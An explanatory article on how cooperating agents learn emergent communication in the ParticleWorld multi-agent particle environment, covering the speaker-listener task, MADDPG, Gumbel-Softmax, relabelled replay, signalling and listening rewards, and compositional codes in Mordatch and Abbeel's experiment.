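# How cooperating agents learn to communicate in ParticleWorld, and whether speakers adapt to listeners they can model

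## What is ParticleWorld, and what do a speaker and a listener have to do in it?

ParticleWorld is a simulated two-dimensional world in which simple agents move among coloured landmarks and send each other symbols. Researchers use it to study emergent communication, which is signalling that agents learn because it helps them earn reward, without being given any meanings in advance. Mordatch and Abbeel (2018), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, built the world to see whether something like a language could arise in this way. Grover, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Policy Representations in Multiagent Systems*, call it ParticleWorld, while the software is called the multi-agent particle environment, or MPE.

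The best-known communication task in ParticleWorld has two agents. The speaker knows which landmark is the goal but cannot move, so it has to send symbols to a listener that can move but does not know the goal. The symbols mean nothing at the start, so the pair can succeed only if both agents learn during training to use them in the same way. Agents that learn this together may still fail with new partners, and Grover and colleagues asked whether a speaker does better when it has some description of its listener.

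### The world

Positions are continuous rather than confined to a grid. Time advances in discrete steps, and every agent acts once per step. Landmarks do not move during a round. At the start of each round, the software places agents and landmarks at random in a square that runs from −1 to 1 in both directions. The Farama Foundation, which now maintains the software, puts the typical distance between them at one to two units.

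Agents move by pushing, which changes their velocity. In the original code, OpenAI's *Multi-Agent Particle Environment* (2018), each step first removes a quarter of an agent's velocity, as friction would. It then adds the force divided by the agent's mass, times 0.1, and shifts the position by the new velocity times 0.1. The default push has a force of 5 and the default mass is 1. An agent that starts at rest and keeps pushing right reaches a velocity of 0.5 in the first step and moves 0.05 units. In the second step it reaches 0.875 and moves 0.0875 units. Its velocity levels off at 2, which is 0.2 units per step, and it crosses the starting square from side to side in 13 steps. A round lasts 25 steps by default, so an agent usually has time to reach a landmark, though a long detour to the wrong one uses up much of that time.

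An agent that can speak also emits one symbol per step from a small fixed vocabulary. To the software a symbol is just a list of numbers with a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else, and nothing in the code ties any symbol to a colour, a place or an action. The other agents receive it as part of their input for the following step. (This means that a listener makes its very first move before any message has arrived.)

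### States, policies and rewards

Formally, this kind of set-up is a partially observable Markov game. At each moment the world is in some state, which here covers the positions, velocities, current message and identity of the goal. Each agent chooses an action, and the state and actions together determine the next state, possibly with some chance involved. "Markov" means that earlier history makes no further difference once the current state is fixed. "Partially observable" means that each agent receives only an observation, which may leave out much of the state. When researchers in this field write that an agent "sees" or "knows" something, they mean that the relevant numbers are part of that observation.

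A policy is the rule that turns an agent's observation into its action. We write it as π(a | o), the probability that the agent takes action a when it observes o. In *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017), the policies are small neural networks with two layers of 64 units and no memory from one step to the next.

One round, from the random placement to the last step, is an episode. After every step each agent receives a reward, which is a single number, and training adjusts the policies to raise the expected total over an episode. Lowe and colleagues weight the total so that early rewards count for more:

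R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ = 0.95.

At that setting, the reward at the last of 25 steps counts 0.29 times as much as the reward at the first, so it is better to arrive early. In a cooperative task the agents share one reward, so neither can gain by making the other worse off, but they also can't tell from the reward which of them made a mistake.

### The speaker-listener task

Lowe and colleagues call the task "cooperative communication". There are three landmarks, one red, one green and one blue, and at the start of each episode the software picks one of them at random as the target. The source code of the Farama Foundation's *Simple Speaker Listener* fixes the rest:

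| | Speaker | Listener |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observes | The target's colour (3 numbers) | Its own velocity (2 numbers), the positions of the three landmarks relative to itself (6), the latest message (3) |
| Can do | Send one of three symbols | Push left, right, up or down, or do nothing |
| Cannot do | Move | Send messages |
| Reward at each step | Minus the squared distance from listener to target | The same |

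Lowe and colleagues write that the listener observes the landmarks' colours, but in the code it gets only their positions, always in the order red, green, blue. For the listener, "red" therefore amounts to "the first pair of coordinates", and nothing in its training prepares it for a different order.

The speaker observes only the target colour, which does not change during an episode. A speaker without memory that has settled on a fixed rule will therefore repeat the same symbol 25 times. It cannot see the listener's movements, so it cannot try another symbol when the listener heads in the wrong direction. It can learn about its listener only through the reward during training, or through extra input that the experimenters add.

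If the listener ignores the messages, it heads for the middle of the landmarks. Lowe and colleagues saw this with several standard training methods, and Mordatch and Abbeel report the same strategy for agents that had no means of communicating.

A listener that doesn't know which of the three landmarks is the target earns the highest average reward by standing at their midpoint, if each is equally likely. Suppose the red landmark is at (0, 0.8), the green at (−0.6, −0.4) and the blue at (0.6, −0.4), so their midpoint is (0, 0). A listener there is at a squared distance of 0.64 from red and 0.52 from each of the others, so its average reward is −0.56 per step. If it stands at green instead, it gets 0 when green is the target, −1.80 when red is and −1.44 when blue is, for an average of −1.08. Standing at red gives an average of −1.20. No other spot beats the midpoint, because the average squared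 distance to a set of points is smallest at their mean.

Averaged over the software's random layouts, a listener that waits in the middle loses 4/9 of a point per step (about 0.44), and one that stands on a random landmark loses 8/9. A listener that understands the speaker loses nothing once it reaches the correct landmark.

### How many codes would work

With three equally likely targets, the speaker has to convey log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A vocabulary of three symbols can carry exactly 1.58 bits in one message, and seven symbols can carry up to 2.81 bits, which is more than the task needs.

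The speaker has little information to convey, but that does not determine which symbol should stand for which colour. A code is the mapping between meanings and messages that a speaker uses or a listener expects. With seven symbols, red can have any of the 7, green any of the remaining 6 and blue any of the remaining 5, which makes 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 codes with one symbol per colour. The three symbols of the released task allow 6 such codes, and the 20 symbols that Mordatch and Abbeel allowed would give 6,840. A speaker that switched between two symbols for red could also succeed, so these counts are on the low side. All of the codes earn the same reward if the listener expects the one that the speaker uses.

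Suppose a listener has learned one of the 210 codes with one speaker, and we pair it with a speaker from a different training run. If every code is equally likely, their codes match completely with probability 1/210, though they may also match in part. When the target is red, the new speaker's symbol is the listener's symbol for red with probability 1/7, and its symbol for green or blue with probability 2/7. With probability 4/7, it is a symbol that the listener's old partner did not use, and training has not determined how the listener responds to it. If the listener then goes to a random landmark, it reaches the right one with an overall probability of 1/7 + (4/7 × 1/3) = 1/3.

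That is the same hit rate as blind guessing, with the same average loss of 8/9 per step. So a listener that trusts a stranger's messages loses about twice as much as one that ignores them and waits in the middle. Training real networks may well produce some codes more often than others, which would shift these figures, but nothing in the reward encourages separately trained pairs to use the same code.

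### The signalling game behind the task

The task is a version of a game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. A sender observes a state and sends a signal to a receiver, who cannot observe the state and uses the signal to choose a response. Each state has one correct response, and both players gain if the receiver picks it. Lewis used the game to explain how a signal can have a meaning by convention. Once both players follow the same code, neither can do better by departing from it alone (a Nash equilibrium), even though another code would have worked just as well.

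Lewis had rational players in mind. The philosopher Brian Skyrms later showed that simple evolutionary dynamics can also produce such codes, without either player reasoning (recounted in Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi, 2023, *Models of symbol emergence in communication*). ParticleWorld is closer to this, since its agents start with arbitrary behaviour that training gradually changes.

Zubek and colleagues treat Mordatch and Abbeel's world as an extension of Lewis's game that gives the players bodies and a space to move in. In one respect, the extension makes it harder for the players to arrive at a code. Lewis's receiver makes a single choice that is either right or wrong, so if it ignores the signal, it can only guess. The listener in ParticleWorld moves through a continuous space, and its reward falls off smoothly with distance, so it can also wait in the middle, which earns more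 reward than guessing and requires no code.

Zubek and colleagues also argue that communication hardly "emerges" in most models of this type, since the designers supply ready-made symbols and a separate channel for sending them. I think this is a fair criticism of the speaker-listener task, where the designers even decide which agent speaks.

 What is left for training to produce is the code.

### Variants and versions

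The Farama Foundation's *Simple Reference* is a two-way variant without fixed speaker and listener roles. Two agents share a world with three landmarks, and each agent observes the other's target but not its own. Both can move and speak. At each step, an agent combines one of ten symbols with one of five movements, which gives it 50 possible actions. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 codes that assign a different symbol to each landmark, and the two agents need not use the same code. By default, each agent's reward gives equal weight to its own distance from its target and the pair's average distance.

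OpenAI released the code alongside the 2017 paper by Lowe and colleagues, but has since archived the repository and expects no further updates. The Farama Foundation took over maintenance, at first inside PettingZoo, its library of multi-agent environments. According to the Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* for PettingZoo, version 1.26.0 removed the particle environments on 26 April 2026, a year after a warning that they would move. They are now in a separate package, MPE2. The Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* for MPE2 date version 1.0.0 to 3 April 2026 and the latest release, 1.1.1, to 11 September 2026. The tasks kept their names and version numbers, so most older programs need only a changed import line.

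Researchers still use ParticleWorld as a benchmark. For example, *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (Kontogiannis, Papathanasiou and colleagues, 2025) tests a new training method on it and on two other sets of cooperative tasks.

Scores from different versions are not strictly comparable. Farama's maintainers adjusted some rewards and observations, and in 2023 they changed the physics so that each step updates an agent's position before its velocity. An agent at rest now starts to move one step later than it did in OpenAI's code. OpenAI recommends using the maintained version except when comparing against results from the old one.

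## Why is it hard for the two agents to learn a signal, and what makes it work?

Training often fails to find a shared code, even though a pair with one earns far more reward than a pair without. At the start, both networks have random parameters, so the speaker's symbols have little to do with the target's colour. A listener that responds to these symbols moves in random directions and loses reward, so training weakens its response. Once the listener's movements no longer depend on the messages, every symbol earns the speaker the same reward, and training has no basis for preferring one symbol over another.

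OpenAI's *Learning to cooperate, compete, and communicate* (2017) reports this deadlock. With standard training methods, a listener that received inconsistent messages often ended up with zero weight on every message input, "effectively deafening itself". The speaker then got no feedback on what it said, which made it hard for training to recover. The researchers tried forcing the listener to use the messages when choosing its movements, but that failed too, because it didn't help the speaker work out what to say.

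### How weak the pull towards a code is at first

A small calculation shows why the beginning is the difficult part. Suppose the listener picks a spot as soon as it receives a symbol and stays there. The speaker sends the right symbol for the target with probability p, and otherwise one of the other two at random. We can measure its consistency by c = (3p − 1)/2, which is 0 for a speaker that picks symbols at random and 1 for one that never errs. The listener goes a fraction d of the way from the midpoint of the landmarks to the landmark that it associates with the symbol. If V is the average squared distance from the midpoint to a landmark (4/9 for random layouts), the average reward per step is

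−V × (1 − 2cd + d²).

This gives the same losses as before: 4/9 when the listener waits in the middle (c = d = 0), 8/9 when it trusts a random speaker (c = 0, d = 1), and 0 when the code is perfect (c = d = 1).

As the speaker becomes more consistent, the reward rises at a rate of 2Vd, so the speaker's incentive is proportional to how strongly the listener responds. As the listener responds more strongly, the reward changes at a rate of 2V(c − d), so training pulls d towards c. While the speaker is still close to random, the listener therefore learns to ignore it, and the speaker loses its incentive to become more consistent.

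In theory, the pair can still learn to communicate. If c is even slightly above zero, the listener gains by leaning a little towards the indicated landmark, and the speaker then gains by becoming more consistent. Bachrach, Eccles and colleagues (2019) point out in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that this doesn't work in some tasks. If a single action is best without communication, the listener should ignore a nearly random speaker altogether.

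In ParticleWorld the way out exists, but it is hard to detect. If a speaker has p = 0.4, then c = 0.1 and the listener's best response is d = 0.1, which gains c²V, or about 0.004 per step. Random differences in layout alone change a waiting listener's loss by much more from one episode to the next, with a standard deviation of about 0.37. A method that evaluates behaviour by total reward would need about 7,000 episodes just to reduce the standard error to the size of the gain, and both policies keep changing in the meantime.

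This fits what Lowe and colleagues observed. Standard policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly in whatever direction seems to raise the reward, did learn to communicate when the agents and landmarks started from fixed, evenly spread positions. They also learned when the listener only had to name the speaker's colour in a single step.

### Two learners at once

Lowe and colleagues suspect that the main problem is an inconsistent training signal. If the speaker sends the right symbol but the listener moves the wrong way, the speaker loses reward for a good choice. Likewise, the listener loses reward for following a symbol correctly whenever the speaker sends the wrong one.

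Most reinforcement learning methods assume a stationary environment. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) defines a stationary environment as one in which the rules for rewards and for the next state stay the same over time, so that the same action in the same state keeps the same expected reward. The speaker is part of the listener's environment, so that environment changes when the speaker uses its symbols differently, even if the listener's own behaviour stays the same. Suppose the speaker mostly uses symbol 2 for red during the first thousand episodes and for blue during the next thousand. The listener can receive identical input in both periods, with the landmarks in the same places and the same symbol, but the movement that used to earn the most reward now earns less.

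The difficulty grows with the number of agents. Lowe and colleagues illustrate this with N agents that each choose 0 or 1 at random and earn a reward only if all of them choose 1. A single trial then moves training in the right direction with probability 0.5^N, which is 1/4 for two agents and about 1/1000 for ten. Their formal statement of this result rewards any unanimous choice, including all 0s, but their proof covers only the case of all 1s. I think the difference matters because, if both conventions earn the reward, their effects on training cancel out on average at the starting point, so neither direction is favored. A speaker and a listener that could settle on any of several equally good codes face a similar problem.

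### MADDPG: a critic with access to everything

Lowe and colleagues developed MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) to deal with this. It extends DDPG, a single-agent method that trains two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates Q, the total discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes a given action now. DDPG adjusts the actor to produce actions with higher estimates.

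If the speaker and the listener each run DDPG separately, the speaker's critic receives only the target's colour and the speaker's symbol, with no information about where the landmarks are or what the listener is doing. In MADDPG, each agent has a centralised critic whose input includes the observations and actions of all agents. In the released version of the speaker-listener task, these total 22 numbers: 3 for the target's colour, 11 for the listener's observation, 3 for the speaker's symbol and 5 for the listener's push.

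The actors get no such extra input, so after training the critics are no longer needed and each agent acts on its own observations alone. The approach suits simulations, where the experimenters can access every agent's observations and actions.

The critic of agent i learns by reducing the squared error

L = E[(Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N) − y)²], where y = rᵢ + γQ′ᵢ(x′, a′₁, …, a′_N).

Here x stands for the observations of all agents and a₁ to a_N for their actions. The target value y is the reward that followed plus γ times an estimate for the next moment, when the observations are x′ and the agents take the actions a′. Suppose the reward is −0.5, the estimate is −6 and γ = 0.95. Then y is −0.5 + 0.95 × (−6) = −6.2. If the critic's estimate was −7, the squared error is 0.64, and training moves the critic's estimate up toward −6.2.

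Both Q′ and the policies that supply a′ are delayed copies of the current networks, which keeps the target value from changing abruptly. At each update, the copies move 1% of the way towards the originals. The method trains on random samples from a replay buffer, which stores up to a million past steps.

The actor with parameters θᵢ and policy μᵢ then follows the gradient

∇J = E[∇μᵢ(oᵢ) × ∇Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N)], with aᵢ = μᵢ(oᵢ).

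A gradient lists how fast a quantity changes as each of its inputs changes. The first factor shows how agent i's action changes when the policy's parameters θᵢ shift slightly. The second shows how the critic's estimate changes when that action shifts slightly and the other actions stay fixed. Their product shows how to change the parameters to raise the estimate.

Lowe and colleagues justify the centralised critic with this identity:

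Given the current state s and every agent's action a₁, …, a_N, the probability of the next state s′ stays the same when the agents' policies change from π₁, …, π_N to π′₁, …, π′_N: P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N, π₁, …, π_N) = P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N) = P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N, π′₁, …, π′_N).

Given the state and every agent's action, the probabilities for the next state don't depend on the policies that produced those actions. Even if the speaker has changed its code since an experience entered the buffer, the experience is still an accurate record of where a push from a particular position led. In this sense, the environment is stationary for the critic even while the policies change.

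However, this argument applies to only a single step. The target value y also depends on what the agents will do next, which changes as they learn, so the critic still has to track a changing target.

A centralised critic also can't revive a listener that is completely deaf. In that case the speaker's symbol makes no difference to the reward, and an accurate critic gives the speaker a gradient of zero. The critic must do its work earlier, while the listener still responds a little. Because its input includes the target and the layout, it can separate the small effect of a symbol from the much larger effect of an easy or difficult layout. OpenAI gives a similar explanation, namely that the critic helps the speaker learn which utterances might be relevant to the other agent's actions. (MADDPG worked equally well on this task when the agents had to learn approximate models of each other's policies.)

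### What the 2017 experiment found

Lowe and colleagues trained pairs with six methods for 25,000 episodes, with ten runs per method.

| Method | How it learns | Episodes in which the listener reached the target | Average distance from the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MADDPG | Actor with a centralised critic | 84.0% | 0.133 |
| DDPG | Actor and critic, separately for each agent | 32.0% | 0.456 |
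| DQN | Estimates the value of each action and picks the best | 24.8% | 0.754 |
| TRPO | Policy gradient with a limit on the size of each change | 20.6% | 1.573 |
| Actor-critic | Policy gradient guided by a critic | 17.2% | 2.071 |
| REINFORCE | Policy gradient from the total reward alone | 13.6% | 3.333 |

The most informative comparison is between MADDPG and DDPG, because they differ mainly in the centralised critic. In the published example, the DDPG speaker always sent the same symbol and the listener went to the middle of the landmarks.

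Waiting in the middle can't fully explain the weaker methods' results. A listener at the midpoint is about 0.6 units from the target on average, and the last four methods in the table did worse. The figure for REINFORCE is greater than 2.83, the diagonal of the starting square, so some of its listeners must have left the square.

The 84.0% is a share of episodes, so it doesn't show how many of the ten runs produced a working code. Ten runs that each succeed 84% of the time would give this average, but so would eight runs that always succeed and two that succeed 20% of the time. Lowe and colleagues therefore also report the share of runs in which the pair learned the correct policy, meaning that the listener consistently reached the target. The two measures can differ in either direction, because a listener with the correct policy sometimes hovers just outside the landmark, which counts as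 a failed episode, and a listener that always heads for the middle sometimes comes close enough to the target to count as a success.

### How a gradient gets through a symbol

MADDPG trains an agent by computing how the critic's estimate changes when the agent's action shifts slightly. This doesn't work directly for symbols, because the speaker sends either symbol 1 or symbol 2, with nothing in between. Lowe and colleagues solve this with the Gumbel-Softmax estimator, which replaces the choice of a symbol with a smooth approximation.

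The speaker's network gives each symbol i a probability πᵢ. To draw a symbol at random with these probabilities, one can take a random number uᵢ between 0 and 1 for each symbol, compute gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ), and pick the symbol with the largest log πᵢ + gᵢ. Picking the largest is still an abrupt choice. Gumbel-Softmax therefore turns the sums into weights that add up to 1:

yᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ).

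The number τ is called the temperature. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the random numbers are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5. The values of g are −0.19, 1.50 and 0.37, and the sums are −0.88, 0.30 and −1.24. Symbol 2 has the largest sum, so it is the symbol drawn, even though symbol 1 was more likely. At τ = 1 the weights are 0.20, 0.66 and 0.14, a blend of all three symbols. At τ = 0.25 they are 0.01, 0.99 and 0.00, almost a pure symbol 2. The weights change smoothly with the probabilities, so a gradient can pass through them to the speaker's network.

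A listener trained on blends may respond poorly to pure symbols after training. The "straight-through" version sends the pure symbol and uses the blend only to compute the gradient. This makes the gradient slightly wrong for the symbol sent, but the listener trains on the kind of message it will receive later.

Vanneste, De Schepper and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared five such methods on the speaker-listener task, with five runs each. In their set-up, the gradient for the speaker comes from the listener's network instead of a critic. The average returns at the end of training were:

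| Method | What it does during training | Return (standard deviation) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gumbel-Softmax | Sends a noisy blend | −21.5 (4.8) |
| Discretise/regularise unit | Adds noise and squeezes the result towards 0 or 1 | −22.3 (4.5) |
| Straight-through Gumbel-Softmax | Sends a pure symbol, takes the gradient from the blend | −24.2 (5.2) |
| Straight-through discretise/regularise unit | Adds noise and rounds, takes the gradient from the unrounded version | −30.0 (9.4) |
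| Straight-through estimator | Rounds without noise, computes the gradient as if it hadn't | −32.2 (6.8) |

The first three are too close together to rank with so few runs. The plain straight-through estimator did worst, and Vanneste and colleagues think this is because it lacks the noise that makes a speaker try different messages. The order was different in a game where five agents had to tell each other numbers between 0 and 255. There, the same estimator was the best of the five methods and Gumbel-Softmax the worst. For general use, Vanneste and colleagues recommend either version of the discretise/regularise unit or straight-through Gumbel-Softmax, which came close to the best result more consistently.

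### Old messages in the replay buffer

Even with a centralised critic, the listener's own input is still non-stationary. The replay buffer stores the listener's past observations, including the symbols it received. If the speaker used symbol 1 for red early in training and now uses symbol 3, many stored experiences still pair symbol 1 with a red target. Training on them teaches the listener a code the speaker no longer uses.

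Ahilan and Dayan (2020), in *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication*, fix this by rewriting the messages. For each experience drawn from the buffer, they run the speaker's current policy on the colour the speaker observed at the time, then replace the old symbol in the listener's stored observation with the new one. This is legitimate because symbols have no physical effect in ParticleWorld, so changing one doesn't alter the positions, the push or the reward of that step. They apply the correction only when training the listener, and the speaker still trains on the symbols it actually sent.

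They tested the correction on a harder version of the task with five landmarks, training each method 20 times. Plain MADDPG's reward matched reliably finding only four of the five landmarks. MAAC, a related method whose critic learns which agents' information to focus on, stalled at about the same level. With the correction, both methods reached all five more often. Individual runs often jumped from the four-landmark level to the full solution, which was rare without the correction. Another remedy, giving the critic the current training iteration number so that it could tell old data from new, didn't help.

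The plateau plausibly occurs because the speaker uses one symbol for two colours. Ahilan and Dayan changed the reward from the squared distance to the plain distance. Under that reward, a listener that can't tell two landmarks apart does as well standing on one as standing halfway between them, so it could settle on one and reach four targets out of five. To improve, the speaker has to use a different symbol for one of the two colours, and the listener has to learn the new symbol before the speaker drops it. Ahilan and Dayan likewise suggest that relabelling lets the listener adapt quickly enough to exploit such improvements.

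The correction also helped when a quarter of the messages were lost, provided that the relabelling dropped a quarter of them too. When the relabelled messages always arrived, the agents did about as well as with plain MADDPG. Pairs trained with message loss also coped better with it later. But *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) found on several ParticleWorld tasks that dropping 20% of messages in training generally gave better results than dropping more, and that at 80% the agents sometimes did much worse.

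Relabelling becomes more complicated when speakers listen to other speakers. In another task by Ahilan and Dayan, three speakers each know one colour that is not the target, and they pass messages along a chain to a listener that must choose among four landmarks. Changing the first speaker's message changes what the second would say, and so on down the chain. Relabelling every message once, without passing the changes on, did not significantly improve on MADDPG. Relabelling in order, from the first speaker to the last, made learning much faster and raised the final reward.

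### Rewards for signalling and listening

MADDPG requires access to both agents' observations and actions during training. Bachrach and colleagues wanted each agent to learn independently from its own experience, so they tackled the deadlock by giving each agent a reason to use the channel before its partner does. They distinguish positive signalling, where the speaker's messages depend on what it observes, from positive listening, where the listener's actions depend on the messages it receives.

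They measure signalling by the mutual information between the message m and the speaker's history x:

I(m; x) = H(m) − H(m | x).

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. A speaker that always sends symbol 1 has H(m) = 0, so its messages carry no information. A speaker that picks one of three symbols at random has an H(m) of 1.58 bits, but knowing the colour doesn't make its symbol any easier to predict, so H(m | x) is also 1.58 bits and the mutual information, which is the difference between them, is zero. If the speaker gives each of three equally likely colours its own symbol, H(m | x) is zero and the mutual information is 1.58 bits.

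Maximising this quantity directly gave poor results. Bachrach and colleagues suspect that the gradients become unmanageable near the best policies, where the speaker's choice is fully determined. They therefore add a term to the speaker's training that favours large values of

λH(m) − (H(m | x) − H_target)².

The first part encourages the speaker to use all its symbols about equally often, and λ sets how much this counts. The second part keeps the randomness of the speaker's symbol choice for any given observation near a target, typically half the maximum, so that its messages depend on what it observes but it still experiments.

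The listener is rewarded for the sum of the absolute differences between its action probabilities and those it would have if the messages were missing. Suppose a listener with five possible actions would choose each with probability 0.2 without a message. After a certain symbol, the probabilities are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. The absolute differences are 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, which add up to 1 out of a possible 2.

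The two terms are meant to keep the channel in use until the ordinary reward can teach the agents to communicate usefully. In the calculation above, they keep c and d away from zero. Neither term rewards useful communication itself. A listener can satisfy its term by running away from the right landmark, and Bachrach and colleagues note that most ways of responding to messages harm performance.

The first test was a one-step task with handwritten digits. The speaker sees an image of one digit and sends one of 20 symbols. The listener gets the symbol and an image of another digit, and has to give the sum of the two digits. Without communication the best possible success rate is 0.1, and a run counted as good if it ended above 0.2. In the second test, Treasure Hunt, one agent can find a treasure efficiently but can't reach it, and its partner can reach the treasure but can find it only through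 an inefficient search. A run counted as good if its reward exceeded 13, the best result in 50 runs without a channel. The table gives the share of good runs out of 50.

| Extra terms | Sum of digits | Treasure Hunt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Positive listening | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Positive signalling | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.94 |

In the digits task, Bachrach and colleagues also tracked how much reward each agent could gain from the channel, given its partner's current behaviour. With the listening term, the speaker's possible gain rose first and the listener's followed. With the signalling term, the listener's rose first. Each term made learning easier for the other agent, as the researchers had predicted. Rewarding the speaker for influencing the listener produced no good runs, probably because a speaker can influence the listener with messages that don't depend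 on the digit.

The listening term helped, whereas OpenAI found that forcing the listener to pay attention didn't work. The two groups used different techniques and tasks, so these results may not conflict. The listening term alone was less effective in Treasure Hunt, where an episode has many steps and the speaker has to work out which of its messages led to a reward. ParticleWorld has the same feature, but Bachrach and colleagues didn't test their method there.

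The terms also don't guarantee a good code. In Treasure Hunt, many pairs settled for a simple convention in which the first agent reports on only one tunnel and its partner searches the rest.

### What newer methods achieve on the task

The 84.0% from 2017 is no longer a useful guide to what training can achieve. Kontogiannis and colleagues report that their 2025 method converges to optimal policies on the speaker-listener task and earns more than four other recent methods. They trained for 10 million steps, or 400,000 episodes of 25 steps, which is 16 times as many as Lowe and colleagues used, so part of the improvement since 2017 may come from longer training.

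One of the methods they compared against is MAPPO, which also has a centralised critic but learns from fresh experience instead of a large replay buffer. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) used MAPPO to study what agents learn in 37 benchmark tasks. On the speaker-listener task, policies with memory beat policies without it by 14.84 points of return, a larger gap than on the other two ParticleWorld tasks they tried (6.50 and 2.50). This is a little surprising, because the target stays the same throughout an episode and the speaker can repeat its symbol at every step, so a pair with a perfect code has almost nothing to remember. Memory may help while the pair is still learning a code, because a listener that combines several symbols from an erratic speaker can make a better guess than one that has only the latest symbol.

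Other recent work tries to reduce the experience that agents need. *MATCHA* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict how the world will respond to the agents' actions, then searches through possible futures before choosing what to do. On three sets of benchmark tasks, one from ParticleWorld, its agents needed no more experience than those of other strong methods that also learn to predict the world, and sometimes less. This kind of planning used to be very slow, but *MATCHA* runs the whole process on graphics processors, which cut training time by a factor of up to 16.3 across its benchmarks.

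## When do the signals come to resemble language, and how can one check what they mean?

The code in the speaker-listener task is a list of three names, one for each colour. Human languages also combine words, so a person who knows "go", "look", "red" and "green" can understand "look at green" without having heard it before. A code is compositional if each part carries a meaning and a listener can understand new combinations of the parts. A speaker that only has to name one colour has nothing to combine, but the agents in Mordatch and Abbeel's original experiment had more to communicate.

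### The grounded-language experiment

In this version of ParticleWorld, every agent can move, direct its gaze at a location, and speak. Each agent has a private goal that specifies an action (go to a place, look at a place, or do nothing), a location, and the agent that should perform the action. For example, the red agent's goal may be for the blue agent to go to the green landmark, but the blue agent cannot observe that goal. An agent can be the speaker for one goal and the listener for another.

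At each step an agent emits one of 20 symbols or stays silent, and speaking costs some reward. In the main experiments the agents can't see each other, so they have to rely on the symbols. All goal locations are at landmarks, which every agent observes in its own randomly rotated frame of reference. An agent at position pᵢ observes a landmark at pⱼ as

Rᵢ(pⱼ − pᵢ),

where Rᵢ is that agent's private rotation. Suppose two agents stand at the same spot, one unit to the left of a landmark. If the first agent's frame has no rotation, it observes the landmark at (1, 0). If the second agent's frame has a quarter turn, it observes the same landmark at (0, 1). A symbol for "right" or "top" would therefore mean different things to different agents, whereas a landmark's colour is the same for all of them.

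All agents run copies of one policy network, each with its own memory. The network applies one shared module to every landmark and another to every incoming stream of symbols, so it works with any number of landmarks or streams.

The training method also differs from MADDPG, which relies on a learned critic. Mordatch and Abbeel made the whole simulation differentiable by smoothing out collisions and using Gumbel-Softmax for the symbols. For each update, they use 1,024 random worlds to compute how a small change in the network alters a symbol, how that symbol alters the listener's later pushes and positions, and how these alter the reward. This gives the speaker a much more precise training signal, but it requires the exact equations of the world, which are rarely available outside a simulation.

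Agents that could communicate earned an average reward of −0.392 in tests, against −0.920 for agents that couldn't, so communication reduced the loss by about 57%. During training, when the symbols were still blends, the communicating agents did slightly better, at −0.332.

### What the agents said, and what they did without symbols

When there were several landmarks and actions, two agents developed a separate symbol for each landmark colour and each type of action. A typical message was "go to", then "green", then silence (the English labels are the researchers'). In larger groups, the agents also developed symbols for one another's colours, which differed from the symbols for landmarks of the same colour.

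The two-agent pairs usually sent "go to" first because moving takes time. On receiving it, the listener set off towards the middle of the landmarks, then turned towards the right one when the colour arrived. If the colour had come first, the listener would have spent a step without information on whether to move. The larger groups had no fixed order; for example, one agent's message was "red agent", "green", "look at". The symbols contribute to the message independently, so what Mordatch and Abbeel describe as a language with syntax is a very simple kind of composition, with no equivalent of the difference between "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog".

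The agents also left out whatever was clear from context. If a world had only one landmark or one type of action, they developed no symbol for it.

Agents responded sensibly to some unfamiliar situations. Listeners never went to landmarks in colours that were new to them. If two landmarks had the colour in the message, the listener went to the midpoint between them. An agent that received two conflicting instructions also did something in between.

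In further experiments, the researchers disabled the symbols and varied what the agents could see of each other. When gaze was visible, the agent with the goal pointed by looking at the landmark, and its partner went there. When only positions were visible, that agent moved to the landmark to guide its partner. When the partner could see neither, the agent pushed its partner to the landmark.

### The two added rewards

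These results came from more than the reward for reaching goals. Mordatch and Abbeel added a penalty for using a large vocabulary. They model each symbol as a draw from a process in which popular symbols become more likely:

p(cₖ) = nₖ / (α + n − 1).

Here nₖ is how often the agents have used symbol k, n is the total across all symbols, and the constant α sets how likely a new symbol is. The added reward is the sum of log p(cₖ) over every symbol the agents utter. Suppose α = 1 and the agents have uttered 100 symbols, of which 60 were symbol 1 and 5 were symbol 2. Using symbol 1 then adds ln 0.60 = −0.51 to the reward, while using symbol 2 adds ln 0.05 = −3.00. If both mean "green", the agents earn more reward by dropping symbol 2.

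The researchers first tried a smaller limit on the number of symbols, but training got stuck with codes that merged different concepts. With 20 symbols and the penalty, the agents used many symbols early in training and later settled on about as many as they needed.

It is less obvious why the penalty should favour composition. Three actions, three landmarks and three agents make 27 possible goals. A compositional code needs 9 symbols, and a code with one symbol per goal needs 27. If the agents use all their symbols equally often (and α is small), each symbol adds ln 9 = 2.20 to the penalty in the first code and ln 27 = 3.30 in the second. But a compositional message has three symbols, so it adds 6.59, twice as much as the single symbol. The limit of 20 symbols rules out the 27-symbol code, but in the smaller worlds the agents had more than enough symbols to give each goal its own, and they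 still composed their messages.

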